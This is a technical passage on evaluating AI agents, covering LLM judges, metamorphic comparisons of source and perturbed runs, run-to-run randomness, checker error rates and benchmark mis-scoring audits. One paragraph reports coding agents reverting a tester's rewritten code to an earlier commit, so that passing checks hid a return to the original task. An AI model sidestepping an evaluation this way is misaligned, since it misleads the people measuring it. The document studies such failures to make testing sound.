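Repeating the same judgment doesn't show that it is right. When Im had a judge model rescore the same τ²-bench runs, the judge agreed with its earlier verdicts 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. The benchmark's scoring has faults too, so the second figure isn't the judge's accuracy. But a tester who had measured only the judge's agreement with itself would have had no reason to doubt it.

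A judge also can't check facts it doesn't receive. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a case in which two leading models scored an agent's plausible answer at 0.85 or higher, although the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. A program could detect this from the record of tool calls. In the hotel task, the program should decide whether the booking changed, and the judge should see only the reply and the question about availability. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each question and, to discourage invented answers, letting it reply "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information.

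## Comparing a run with its perturbed counterpart

To find out whether a small change to a task affects an agent, a tester compares a source run with a follow-up run. If only the wording of the instruction changes, both runs start from the same state, and the tester can compare their final states directly. If the tester changes the environment, the final states can differ even when the agent does the same job in both runs.

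Suppose the tester renames inbox/ to incoming/ before the follow-up run and updates the instruction to match. The source run ends in state A. In the follow-up run, the agent files the same three invoices, records 250.50 and leaves the 2025 invoice in place. A direct comparison of the final states shows a difference because the 2025 invoice is in inbox/ in one and incoming/ in the other.

### Mapping source states to follow-up states

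The remedy is a map, m, that turns any state of the source environment into the corresponding state of the follow-up environment. Here m changes inbox/ to incoming/ in every file's path and leaves everything else alone. If the source run goes from s₀ to s, the follow-up run starts in m(s₀) and ends in some state s′. The two runs have the same outcome when

m(s) ~ s′.

The tester often already has m, because the script that renamed the folder in the starting state can also rename it in the source run's final state.

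A good map preserves which states count as the same outcome and which don't. The table compares this map with three bad alternatives. The source run ended in state A, and cole's invoice happens to contain the words "our billing inbox".

| What the follow-up run left | Same outcome as A? | Rename the folder | No map | Replace the word "inbox" everywhere | Treat both folder names as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
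| Three invoices filed, the 2025 invoice in incoming/ | Yes | Match | Differ | Differ | Match |
| Three invoices filed, but incoming/ renamed back to inbox/ | No | Differ | Match | Differ | Match |
| All four invoices filed | No | Differ | Differ | Differ | Differ |

Replacing the word everywhere causes a false difference because it also edits the text of cole's invoice. Treating both names as one hides a real difference, since any program that now looks for new invoices in incoming/ won't find that folder. Comparing without a map causes both kinds of error. The new name must also be unused in the source environment, or m will merge two folders.

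Agents sometimes undo the tester's change, as in the second row. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote software projects into equivalent code before asking agents to fix faults in them. One agent saw in the project's history that the latest commit had added the odd code, so it restored the earlier version before making its fix. Agents did this often enough that Mahmud and colleagues limited how many files could receive decoy code. A checker that only runs the project's tests would pass such a run, although the agent had in effect returned to the source task.

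### Comparing the changes instead

The tester can also compare the two state differences. This leaves out everything neither run touched, but file paths still need the map because one list contains "removed from inbox/" and the other contains "removed from incoming/". Which comparison is easier depends on what the tester changed.

| Change before the follow-up run | Final states of two correct runs | State differences of two correct runs |
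|---|---|---|
| inbox/ renamed incoming/ | Match after mapping | Match after mapping |
| 400 unrelated letters added to another folder | Differ by the letters | Match |
| The empty folder archive/2026/ removed | Match | Differ, because the agent has to create the folder |
| A 2026 invoice for 10.00 added to inbox/ | Differ by a known rule | Differ by a known rule |

In the last row the map also has to change the result, by adding one file to the archive and 10.00 to the total.

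This rule doesn't work when the source run fails. If the agent gave up without moving anything, the rule predicts that the follow-up run will file only the new invoice and record 10.00, which nobody would expect. The tester can either limit the rule to source runs that pass or compare only what happened to the original four invoices. Renaming a folder doesn't cause this problem, because m also gives a sensible result for a failed run.

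### Checking the map before using it

A map is software and can have bugs. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) changed the tools through which agents act, for example by merging several tools into one or splitting one action across several calls. Their software translates the new calls back into the original actions, so both runs act on the same kind of database and the final states can be compared without a map. To test the translation, they converted each task's known solution into the new form, ran it, and checked that it produced the original actions. In about 50,000 such checks, they found three errors, all before they tested any model.

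An office version of this test would run a short script that files the invoices correctly in both environments, and m should report a match. The tester should also write scripts that make known mistakes, such as renaming the folder back, to check that m reports a difference.

Translation can also be too forgiving. Some agents kept calling tools by their old names, and Liu and colleagues normally rejected those calls. When they executed the intended action instead, some of the failures disappeared, mostly for older and smaller models. Either policy is acceptable, but executing the intended action hides the agent's failure to adapt to the new tools. Tool changes affect recent models too, since equivalent sets of tools changed the success rates of two recent closed models by 32 percentage points.

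### ReliabilityBench's action metamorphic relations

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, January 2026) gives a general definition of an action metamorphic relation. It is a pair (φ, ψ), where φ transforms the task description and ψ: S → S specifies how the states should correspond. For example, φ might replace "tomorrow" with a date. In most cases ψ is the identity, so the states should correspond without any change.

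When ψ is the identity, Gupta's condition requires only that both runs get the same verdict. Reading ψ as a map would require them to have the same outcome. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob, and the checker looks for a confirmed reservation in his name on flight AA-500. If the source run books only that flight and the follow-up run books both it and the more expensive BA-200, both runs pass and the relation holds, even though the follow-up run leaves Bob with two tickets.

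The condition also starts both runs from the same state, S₀, so it covers rewording but not a renamed folder. Covering the renamed folder would require ψ to act on the starting state as well, and the follow-up run might need its own version of the checker.

The experiment covered 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It used two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds self-criticism after failures. Each agent tried each task twice per setting, with and without simulated tool faults. These are the success rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

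| Agent design | Original instruction | Strongest rewording tested |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| Reflexion | 96.3% | 86.3% |
| Both | 96.88% | 88.12% |

The last row corresponds to 155 and 141 successes out of 160 runs, so it pools the runs with and without tool faults. Each task contributed eight runs at each level, so the runs aren't independent. Treating them as independent would give a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 14 points for the drop, but two tasks that went from nearly always passing to nearly always failing could account for all 14 extra failures.

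The drop is reasonable evidence that rewording made this model fail more often on these 20 tasks. GPT-4o's success rate also fell, by about 6 points. The drop is weak evidence about other tasks, and we can infer little from it about current models, which are several generations newer. Gupta also concludes that the simpler ReAct design is more robust, but at the strongest rewording the two designs differed by only three successes out of 80 (72 and 69).

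### How often two runs disagree anyway

Agents behave randomly to some extent, so two runs of an unchanged task can end differently. Suppose an agent ends in state A in 90% of source runs and in state C, where the 2025 invoice is deleted, in the other 10%. Two independent runs agree if both end in A (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both end in C (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). They disagree in the remaining 18% of cases, even though the tester hasn't changed anything.

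For outcome classes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, this baseline disagreement is

1 − Σ pᵢ².

*Information as Distinctions* (2013) describes the same quantity as the average distance between two independent draws, where the distance is 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't.

Now suppose that after the folder is renamed, the agent ends in A only 70% of the time and in C 30% of the time. If qᵢ are the new probabilities, a source run and a follow-up run disagree with probability

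1 − Σ pᵢqᵢ = 1 − (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.34.

The mismatch rate with the new folder name was 34%, but 18% would have occurred anyway, so only the excess of 16 points is evidence that renaming the folder mattered. For the same reason, a single mismatch proves very little. The review *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) notes that a statistical oracle can't decide whether a single test case has passed.

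The consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues gives the baseline rate at which two runs' verdicts differ. If a task's score is C = (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that a run passes, two runs get different verdicts with probability (1 − C)/2. An agent that passes 90% of the time has a score of 0.64, which again gives 18%.

An agent's results can vary between runs even when the model's temperature is set to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next word each time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs per task in each of twelve setups. Within a setup, the score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and scores still varied at temperature zero. In one setup, the agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run, but could be expected to solve only 15.5%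 of them in all five of five runs.

An overall score can stay steady across runs while results on individual tasks vary widely. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images, repeated its evaluation three times and found standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. But an agent that passed each of 500 tasks half the time would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points in its overall score, even though two runs would disagree on about half the tasks. The tester therefore needs a baseline for each task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against borrowing an estimate from another model or set of tasks, because the variation depends on the model, tasks and test setup together.

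### Estimating the excess from repeated runs

The tester runs both versions of the task several times and counts the pairs whose outcomes differ. Suppose ten source runs produce outcome A nine times and outcome C once, and ten follow-up runs produce A seven times and C three times.

| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Pairs that disagree | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two source runs | 45 | 9 | 20% |
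| Two follow-up runs | 45 | 21 | 47% |
| One source run and one follow-up run | 100 | 34 | 34% |

The excess over the source baseline is 14 points, close to the true 16. But the 100 mixed pairs come from 20 runs, so they provide much less evidence than 100 independent comparisons would.

A permutation test takes account of this. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use one to compare a model's answers to two versions of a prompt. The tester pools all 20 final states, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and repeats the split many times. If the new folder name made no difference, the real split should look like one of these random ones. Here 58% of random splits divide the four Cs at least as unevenly as the real split of one and three, so these runs are no evidence of an effect. The tester would need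 about 60 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% level.

### Equal rates with different outcomes

Even with unlimited runs, the excess can be zero when the two versions have different distributions of outcomes. Suppose the agent sometimes renames the invoices by date, leaving state F.

| Version | State A | State F | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
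| Source | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Follow-up | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Two source runs disagree 34% of the time, and so do a source run and a follow-up run. The excess disagreement is therefore zero, even though the agent deletes the 2025 invoice twice as often in follow-up runs. The excess can also be negative, for example when source runs have two possible outcomes and the new version makes the agent always choose the more likely one.

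The tester can fix this by including the disagreement between follow-up runs, which is 32% in this example. Subtracting the average of the two baselines from the mixed rate gives

0.34 − (0.34 + 0.32)/2 = 0.01.

This quantity equals ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)², so it is zero only if every outcome class has the same probability in both versions. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a related comparison, between two samples and within each, to check which model an online service is running. Rauba and colleagues compare the mixed pairs only with the source pairs. That works for many changes, but if they scored each pair of runs only as the same or different, their test could not detect the change in this example. They warn that a non-significant result doesn't show that the distributions are identical.

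A realistic number of runs might not be enough to detect a value as small as 0.01. The report should also give the number of runs in each class so that readers can see the extra deletions.

### Perturbation studies with and without a baseline

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested ten recent models on 50 tasks from two benchmarks. They ran each original task and its twelve altered versions once each, and attributed any difference between the original run and an altered run to the alteration. Some alterations removed information that the agent then had to ask for, while others added irrelevant or false information.

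Every model scored lower on the altered tasks in both benchmarks. That would be very unlikely if the alterations had no effect, so the general conclusion that they lower scores is sound. Smaller differences are much less certain. For example, Kimi-K3 scored 40.0 on one benchmark's original tasks and 39.0 on the altered ones, which could easily be chance. Using each original run in twelve pairs adds to the uncertainty, because one lucky run can produce twelve apparent failures.

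Xu and colleagues also examined 30 pairs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed the original task and failed the altered one. If an agent passes a task 80% of the time and the alteration has no effect, 16% of pairs will still show this pattern (0.8 × 0.2). Reading the transcripts helps separate chance failures from those caused by the alteration. In 13 of the 30 failures, the agent accepted a corrupted value and used it in later steps, but such a value can also come from the agent's own earlier mistake.

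Mahmud and colleagues ran each of 54 programming tasks 20 times unchanged, as a baseline, and ran 20 rewritten versions of each task once. They did this for 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. The success rate was lower on the rewritten versions in 13 of the 16 combinations, by up to 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in six. Three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the largest drop.

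Even 20 runs per version were too few to judge individual tasks, because only differences of about 25 points or more could be distinguished from chance. Of 432 single-task comparisons, 14 reached that threshold. Chance alone could produce up to about 22, so those 14 are not evidence that any particular task was affected.

They ran each rewritten version only once because they wanted the average effect. With R altered runs in total and K runs of each version, the variance of the estimated success rate is

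(Kσ² + ν)/R,

where σ² measures how much the versions differ in difficulty and ν is the agent's own randomness. For a fixed R, the variance is lowest when K is 1. A tester who wants to know about one particular change, such as the name incoming/, should do the opposite and repeat that version many times.

### Fixing the relation in advance

All these rates depend on how finely the relation divides the outcomes. Suppose the source runs end in A, F and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the follow-up runs end in them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. In this case, renaming the folder has made the agent more likely to rename the invoices.

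| Relation | Two source runs disagree | Source and follow-up disagree | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte equality, with different timestamps in every run | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| A, F and C are all different | 54% | 63% | 9 points |
| A and F count as the same | 18% | 18% | 0 points |
| Everything counts as the same | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Making the relation coarser can only lower the disagreement rates. This makes the results look more stable, but it can also prevent the comparison from detecting a change. With A and F merged, the comparison can't detect the new names, however many runs it uses. That is a problem only if the names matter, for example because another program looks up invoices by name. *Model Equality Testing* notes that coarse descriptions of text have the same weakness, since they can make two different distributions appear identical. Byte equality can't detect a change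 either, because every pair disagrees. Between these extremes, merging harmless variants can make a change in the remaining classes easier to detect.

A tester who sees the results before choosing an equivalence relation can pick the one that supports their preferred conclusion, perhaps without meaning to. If there is no real effect, testing five independent relations at the 5% level still gives a 23% chance of at least one significant result. The chance is lower for overlapping relations, but still above 5%.

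The tester should therefore write down the map, the relation, the number of runs and the statistical test before starting the follow-up runs. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly advise deciding what an analysis of agents' logs should establish before beginning it. Trial source runs help find fields that vary on their own, but they shouldn't count towards the baseline. The tester has already adjusted the relation to make those runs agree, so including them would make the baseline too low and the excess too high.

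Sometimes the runs reveal a mistake in the relation or the task. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks had nearly halved the measured rate at which frontier agents passed a task five times out of five. The tester should correct a faulty rule even if it was set before the runs, then rescore both the source and follow-up runs and report the results under the old and new rules. If the correction changes the conclusion, a new set of runs can show whether the new result holds up.

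## Measuring how often a comparison rule is wrong

A tester can correct a faulty rule and rescore the runs, but only after someone notices the fault, which usually looks like a mistake by the agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests coding agents on reviving old software, lists 28 defects in its own checkers. Twenty-four of them rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the developers had first blamed the model.

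### Testing a rule on known cases

States A to F make a small test set because their correct answers are known. The tester compares each one with A. In the table, the canonical form covers the files, and each file is opened to compare its contents. The office reads only totals.csv.

| Final state | How it differs from A | Same outcome as A? | Byte equality | Canonical form | Canonical form and effect log |
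|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A again | Written a minute later | Yes | Differ | Match | Match |
| B | Listing order, times, final newline | Yes | Differ | Match | Match |
| C | The 2025 invoice deleted | No | Differ | Differ | Differ |
| D | Links to files in a temporary folder | No | Differ | Match | Match |
| E | Invoices emailed to an outsider | No | Differ | Match | Differ |
| F | Invoices renamed by date | No | Differ | Differ | Differ |

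Byte equality returns "differ" every time and still gets four of the six right. A test set that consists mostly of damaging changes will therefore give a useless rule a high score. The canonical form wrongly matches D and E. The effect log fixes E, but D still requires the cleanup test. For F, the test set also needs a second expected answer that records whether a checker should pass it.

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of solutions to 222 agent tasks. Of these, 1,566 are correct and 3,427 are wrong. The correct ones include 840 with cosmetic changes and 504 that reach the result through a different implementation or route. They asked 19 models to write checkers without seeing the solutions. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21% to 70% of the correct solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong ones. In the records they analysed further,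 about nine in ten wrongful rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task, a fault that running one correct solution would have revealed.

**Planting faults.** An easy way to make a wrong run is to remove the last database change from a correct one, as Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did in *Veritas*. Other faults take more thought. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) warns that a checker that takes its expected values from the run can accept results that are wrong but consistent with one another. Suppose a checker adds up the invoices in the archive and compares the sum with totals.csv. An agent that overlooks the 50.50 invoice and records 200.00 will pass, because the invoice is missing from both the archive and the total. The checker would catch a wrong total planted on its own, so planting only that fault would not reveal this weakness.

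The tester should also confirm that each planted fault changes the outcome. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) repeated the last write of a correct run in 48 AppWorld tasks, and 39 of the edited runs passed. But in 33 of those, AppWorld counted no additional write, so only six were confirmed checker errors.

The test set also needs testing. If the tester deletes one check from the rule and the rule still gives the same answers, the set can't show whether that check works. For example, deleting the check on the 2025 invoice should make state C match state A. Yin et al. and Zhang et al. both require this.

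Harmless cases are most useful when they resemble damage. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a checker whose 25 reports on planted faults included no false alarms, but which raised false alarms on two of five harmless inputs designed to look like defects. For the invoices, an archive of links to a permanent folder is a good harmless case to test alongside state D, if no auditor will inspect the archive.

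Several people or agents should solve the task from the instruction alone, because someone who writes both the rule and its tests can make the same wrong assumption in both. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, GPT-6 Astra's checker for a credit-card task listed the permitted tools but left out a read-only query that the task allows. The model's own trial solution left out the query too, and the checker rejected all nine correct solutions in the hidden set. *From Dead Code* adds that if separately written solutions agree with one another but not with the reference answer, the reference may be wrong, although the solutions may also share a mistake.

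**Blind labels.** To estimate a rule's error rate on real runs, the tester draws pairs of final states at random from those runs, since planted cases are chosen by the tester and can't give that rate. The tester shuffles the pairs and shows each one to two people, along with the instruction and the list of observers. They decide whether the states are the same outcome without seeing the rule's answer, which could sway them. If a rule makes no mistakes on n random pairs of equivalent states, its false-difference rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 such pairs.

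### How errors distort a reported rate

Let v be the true violation rate, which here is the share of pairs whose outcomes really differ. Let a be the false-difference rate, the share of equivalent pairs that the rule reports as different, and b the false-match rate, the share of different pairs that it reports as the same. The rule correctly reports v(1 − b) of all pairs as different and wrongly reports another (1 − v)a, so

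observed rate = v(1 − b) + (1 − v)a.

With v = 5%, a = 10% and b = 20%, this is what happens to 1,000 pairs:

| | Rule reports a difference | Rule reports a match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really different | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Really the same | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The observed rate is 13.5%, and 95 of the 135 reported differences (about 70%) are spurious. The rule judges about 90% of equivalent pairs correctly, but there are so many of these pairs that its errors on them outnumber the real differences.

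Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

v = (observed − a)/(1 − a − b) = (0.135 − 0.10)/0.70 = 5%.

The correction works only if a + b is less than 1. At exactly 1, the rule reports differences equally often whether or not they exist, and no correction can recover the true rate. The estimates of a and b must also be accurate. When real differences are rare, an error in a matters much more than an error in b. If a were really 12%, the same observed rate would give 2.2% instead of 5%, while raising b from 20% to 30% would give only 5.8%. If the observed rate is lower than a, the formula gives a negative number, so either chance has affected the sample or the estimate of a is too high. The correction also adjusts only the total and can't identify which reported differences are the 95 spurious ones.

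The hardest condition to meet is that the error rates are the same in the runs being corrected as in the runs used to measure them. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) provides counts for testing this. It compared an oracle's verdicts with the rejections made by a final check on an agent's finished work. In 229 retail runs, the check rejected 16 of 92 correct runs (a = 17%) and missed 54 of 137 incorrect ones (b = 39%). We can use these rates to correct the results from another agent setup and from airline tasks.

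| Runs | Share rejected | Share after correction | Share really incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, the setup used to measure a and b | 43% | 60% | 60% |
| Retail, another setup | 30% | 30% | 64% |
| Airline | 55% | 87% | 71% |

The first row is right by construction. The correction has almost no effect in the second, because the check missed 58% of the incorrect runs in that setup rather than 39%. The airline sample is small (58 runs), but the correction there turns an underestimate into an overestimate of about the same size.

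The same problem can affect a comparison between source and follow-up runs. If a is the same for both sets of runs, and so is b, the false differences cancel when the tester subtracts one rate from the other, but the remaining gap is multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a = 10% and b = 20%, the 16-point excess from renaming inbox/ would appear as about 11 points. But if the rule handles the new folder name badly, a rises only in the comparisons with follow-up runs, and the tester may blame the agent for the rule's errors.

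A tester with enough labels doesn't need the correction. In the example, people would find that about 30% of the 135 reported differences were real and 1.2% of the 865 reported matches were false, which together give the true count of 50 differences. But a random sample of 50 reported matches would contain no false match more than half the time, so testers still need planted faults to find out what the rule misses.

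### An audit of 150 runs scored as failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked how often benchmarks wrongly recorded a failure. They drew public runs from five benchmarks, spreading the sample across agents or, for OSWorld, across applications. After they set aside eight runs for practice, 150 remained, all with a score of zero.

Two models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed the recorded reasoning, actions and screenshots from all 150 runs. They labelled each run as a genuine failure by the agent, a correct result that the checker rejected, a broken task, or unclear, and gave a cause for each genuine failure. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the label or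 the cause, and 30 on which they agreed. Where the two groups agreed, their label was final, and a majority vote decided the rest. For the other 46 runs, the models' shared label was final.

| Benchmark | Runs | Genuine failures | Wrongly rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
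| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong, or 15.3% (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases (10.7% of all verdicts), the checker rejected a correct result, and in the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken. A better comparison rule could correct only the 16. One broken OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data, and an AssistantBench search for places to eat ended in a search-engine error and a CAPTCHA.

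The differences between benchmarks partly reflect how they check results. WebArena's checks include comparing answers as text, and 5 of 23 failures were wrongful rejections. In one of them, the agent had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book. OSWorld inspects the final state of the machine, and its checkers rejected valid alternative solutions in 8 of 57 cases. WorkArena checks particular fields in business records, and the audit found no wrong verdicts among its 24 runs. The samples are small, and the 95% intervals for wrongful rejection are roughly 10% to 42% for WebArena, 7% to 25% for OSWorld and 0% to 14% for WorkArena.

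The labels are uncertain as well. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. The reviewers also knew that the checker had failed every run, because the labels were explanations of a failure, and this may have made them more likely to agree with it. Without screenshots, the number of wrongful rejections found fell from 14 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 6 for Claude.

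The 10.7% is the share of failed runs that were really correct, so it differs from a in the formula, which is the share of correct runs that fail. Suppose 10.7% of an agent's failed runs were really correct and all its passes are right. If it passes 60 runs out of 100, a is about 7%, but if it passes only 20, a is about 30%.

Measuring *a*, the share of successful runs that a checker rejects, also requires labels for the runs that the checker passed. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), the source of 93 of the audited runs, provides expert labels for 1,302 runs of web agents. On the test portion, the official checkers accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful, so *a* was about 44%. One checker required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing it.

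### Runs that pass when they should fail

The audit sampled only failures, so its results, including WorkArena's 0 of 24, can't show how often these benchmarks accept a bad run. Abrich edited correct WorkArena runs so that they also filled in a field the task hadn't mentioned. When the checker ran once, after the agent submitted the form, it passed all 36 edited runs that had usable evidence. Checking after every step caught many of these changes but not all.

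In both WorkArena and AppWorld, every confirmed error was a checker accepting a run that had made an unrequested change. The checkers rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or wrong work, and the nine they accepted were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value. These results support using the closed-world rule, but they don't give an error rate, because Abrich designed the edits after reading the checkers' code. The AppWorld errors were easy to fix, since a check that counted new records rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct runs.

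*Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* works from ordinary runs instead. For each benchmark, it calculates the lowest and highest success rates that the saved evidence allows. The evidence fully supported AppWorld's score of 73.3%, but it supported only about 71% for the retail tasks of τ³-bench, which had an official score of 77.0%. The phone benchmark AndroidWorld had an official score of 61.0%, but the evidence allowed anything from 15.9% to 65.9% because half of the results couldn't be determined. Testers can't measure wrongful passes without saved final states.

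### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues put many of these requirements into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its term "outcome validity" means that a run gets a positive result if and only if the agent has completed the task. For benchmarks that compare final states, it has three criteria:

| Criterion | Invoice example | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The reference includes every state that success can produce | Accept F if the office allows new names | Rejecting correct work |
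| The check covers irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones | Look at the 2025 invoice | Missing side effects |
| The expected state is too complex to reach by a trivial change | Require the moved files as well as the total | Passing an agent that did almost nothing |

A text comparison should accept equivalent wording, account for words such as "not" that change the meaning, and reject an answer that lists every possibility. If a model does the judging, there should be evidence that its verdicts match people's.

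Seven of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had flaws in outcome validity. Some flaws appear only over time. In OSWorld's Chrome section, website changes had broken 13 of 46 problems, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points. Each checklist item gets a yes or no, so a benchmark can satisfy an item and still have an unknown error rate. Under the checklist, developers should therefore quantify how any flaws they can't remove affect the results.

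### Whether checker errors change rankings

Suppose a checker rejects a share a of correct runs and accepts a share b of incorrect runs. An agent with true success rate s then has an expected pass rate of s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b. If a and b are the same for every agent and a + b is less than 1, the errors shrink the gaps between agents' expected pass rates but don't change their order. The ranking can still change if the error rates differ between agents or if the gaps are small enough for chance to reverse them.

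Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that grading error rates on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard differed greatly between two agents. The leaderboard's general-purpose agent trailed an agent built for τ-bench's airline tasks by 13 points. But τ-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends, and the general-purpose agent often stopped without formally ending it. Only 51% of its runs were graded, compared with 98% for the other agent, and the leaderboard recorded the ungraded runs as failures. When Liu graded every run, the two agents tied overall, and 48 of 351 pairwise orderings reversed. Part of the general-purpose agent's gain came from tasks that a run passes if it leaves the database unchanged.

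The repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 had a milder effect. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found problems in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. One checker required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention. When they tested 19 agents on the old and repaired versions, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 means the same order, and no agent moved more than three places.

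*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected annotation errors in a database-query benchmark, which moved some of the 16 agents it ranked by as many as nine places. A perfect comparison rule wouldn't have prevented those errors.

Changes in the order of agents near the top of a leaderboard may mean very little. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, where stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions and reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores. But deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight. The original order of neighbours was mostly noise, so the reversals aren't good evidence that the tests favoured particular agents. However, the stricter tests did reduce the number of agents that couldn't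 be distinguished from the leader from 23 to five.

### Why stronger agents may meet more false rejections

If a checker rejects 10% of correct runs and never accepts an incorrect one, it lowers the measured success rate by more percentage points for an agent that succeeds more often, because only correct runs can be wrongly rejected.

| Correct runs out of 100 | Recorded failures | Wrongly rejected | Share of failures that are wrong |
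|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 73 | 3 | 4% |
| 60 | 46 | 6 | 13% |
| 90 | 19 | 9 | 47% |

A checker that seemed adequate for weak agents can therefore account for almost half of a strong agent's failures, even if its error rate hasn't changed.

The error rate may also rise with ability, because stronger agents find valid solutions that the checker's author didn't foresee. Claude Opus 4.5's upgrade of a basic economy ticket may be an example, depending on how one reads the airline's policy. The expert labels from Lù and colleagues allow a rough test on WebArena:

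| Agent | Success according to experts | Success according to checkers | Minimum share of successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 18% |

We calculated the last column. Its values are minimums because any runs that the checkers wrongly accepted would hide further wrong rejections. The two strongest agents lost much more than the other two, and the checkers ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. This fits the idea that error rates rise with ability, but the data cover only four agents, all of them old, with fewer than 100 tasks each. The agents might also differ in how they phrase answers, which has little to do with ability.

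The Terminal-Bench repairs give mixed evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 gained over seven points more than the overall trend predicted, and the two weakest agents lost accuracy. But GPT-5.4, also a strong model, gained less than predicted. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs could do little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks. Some repairs also replaced outdated software or raised memory limits, and gains from those changes don't show that a checker had rejected an unusual solution. A cleaner test would compare how often the checker rejects correct runs by weak and strong agents on the same tasks.

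A tester with limited time should start with the strongest agent's failures, since they probably contain the highest share of checker mistakes. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) did this with about 60 runs by GPT-6 Astra and found correct results that had been marked as failures. The tester should then apply any correction to every agent's stored runs. If the tester changes only the reviewed verdicts, the strongest agent's score will rise while similar mistakes still count against the others.
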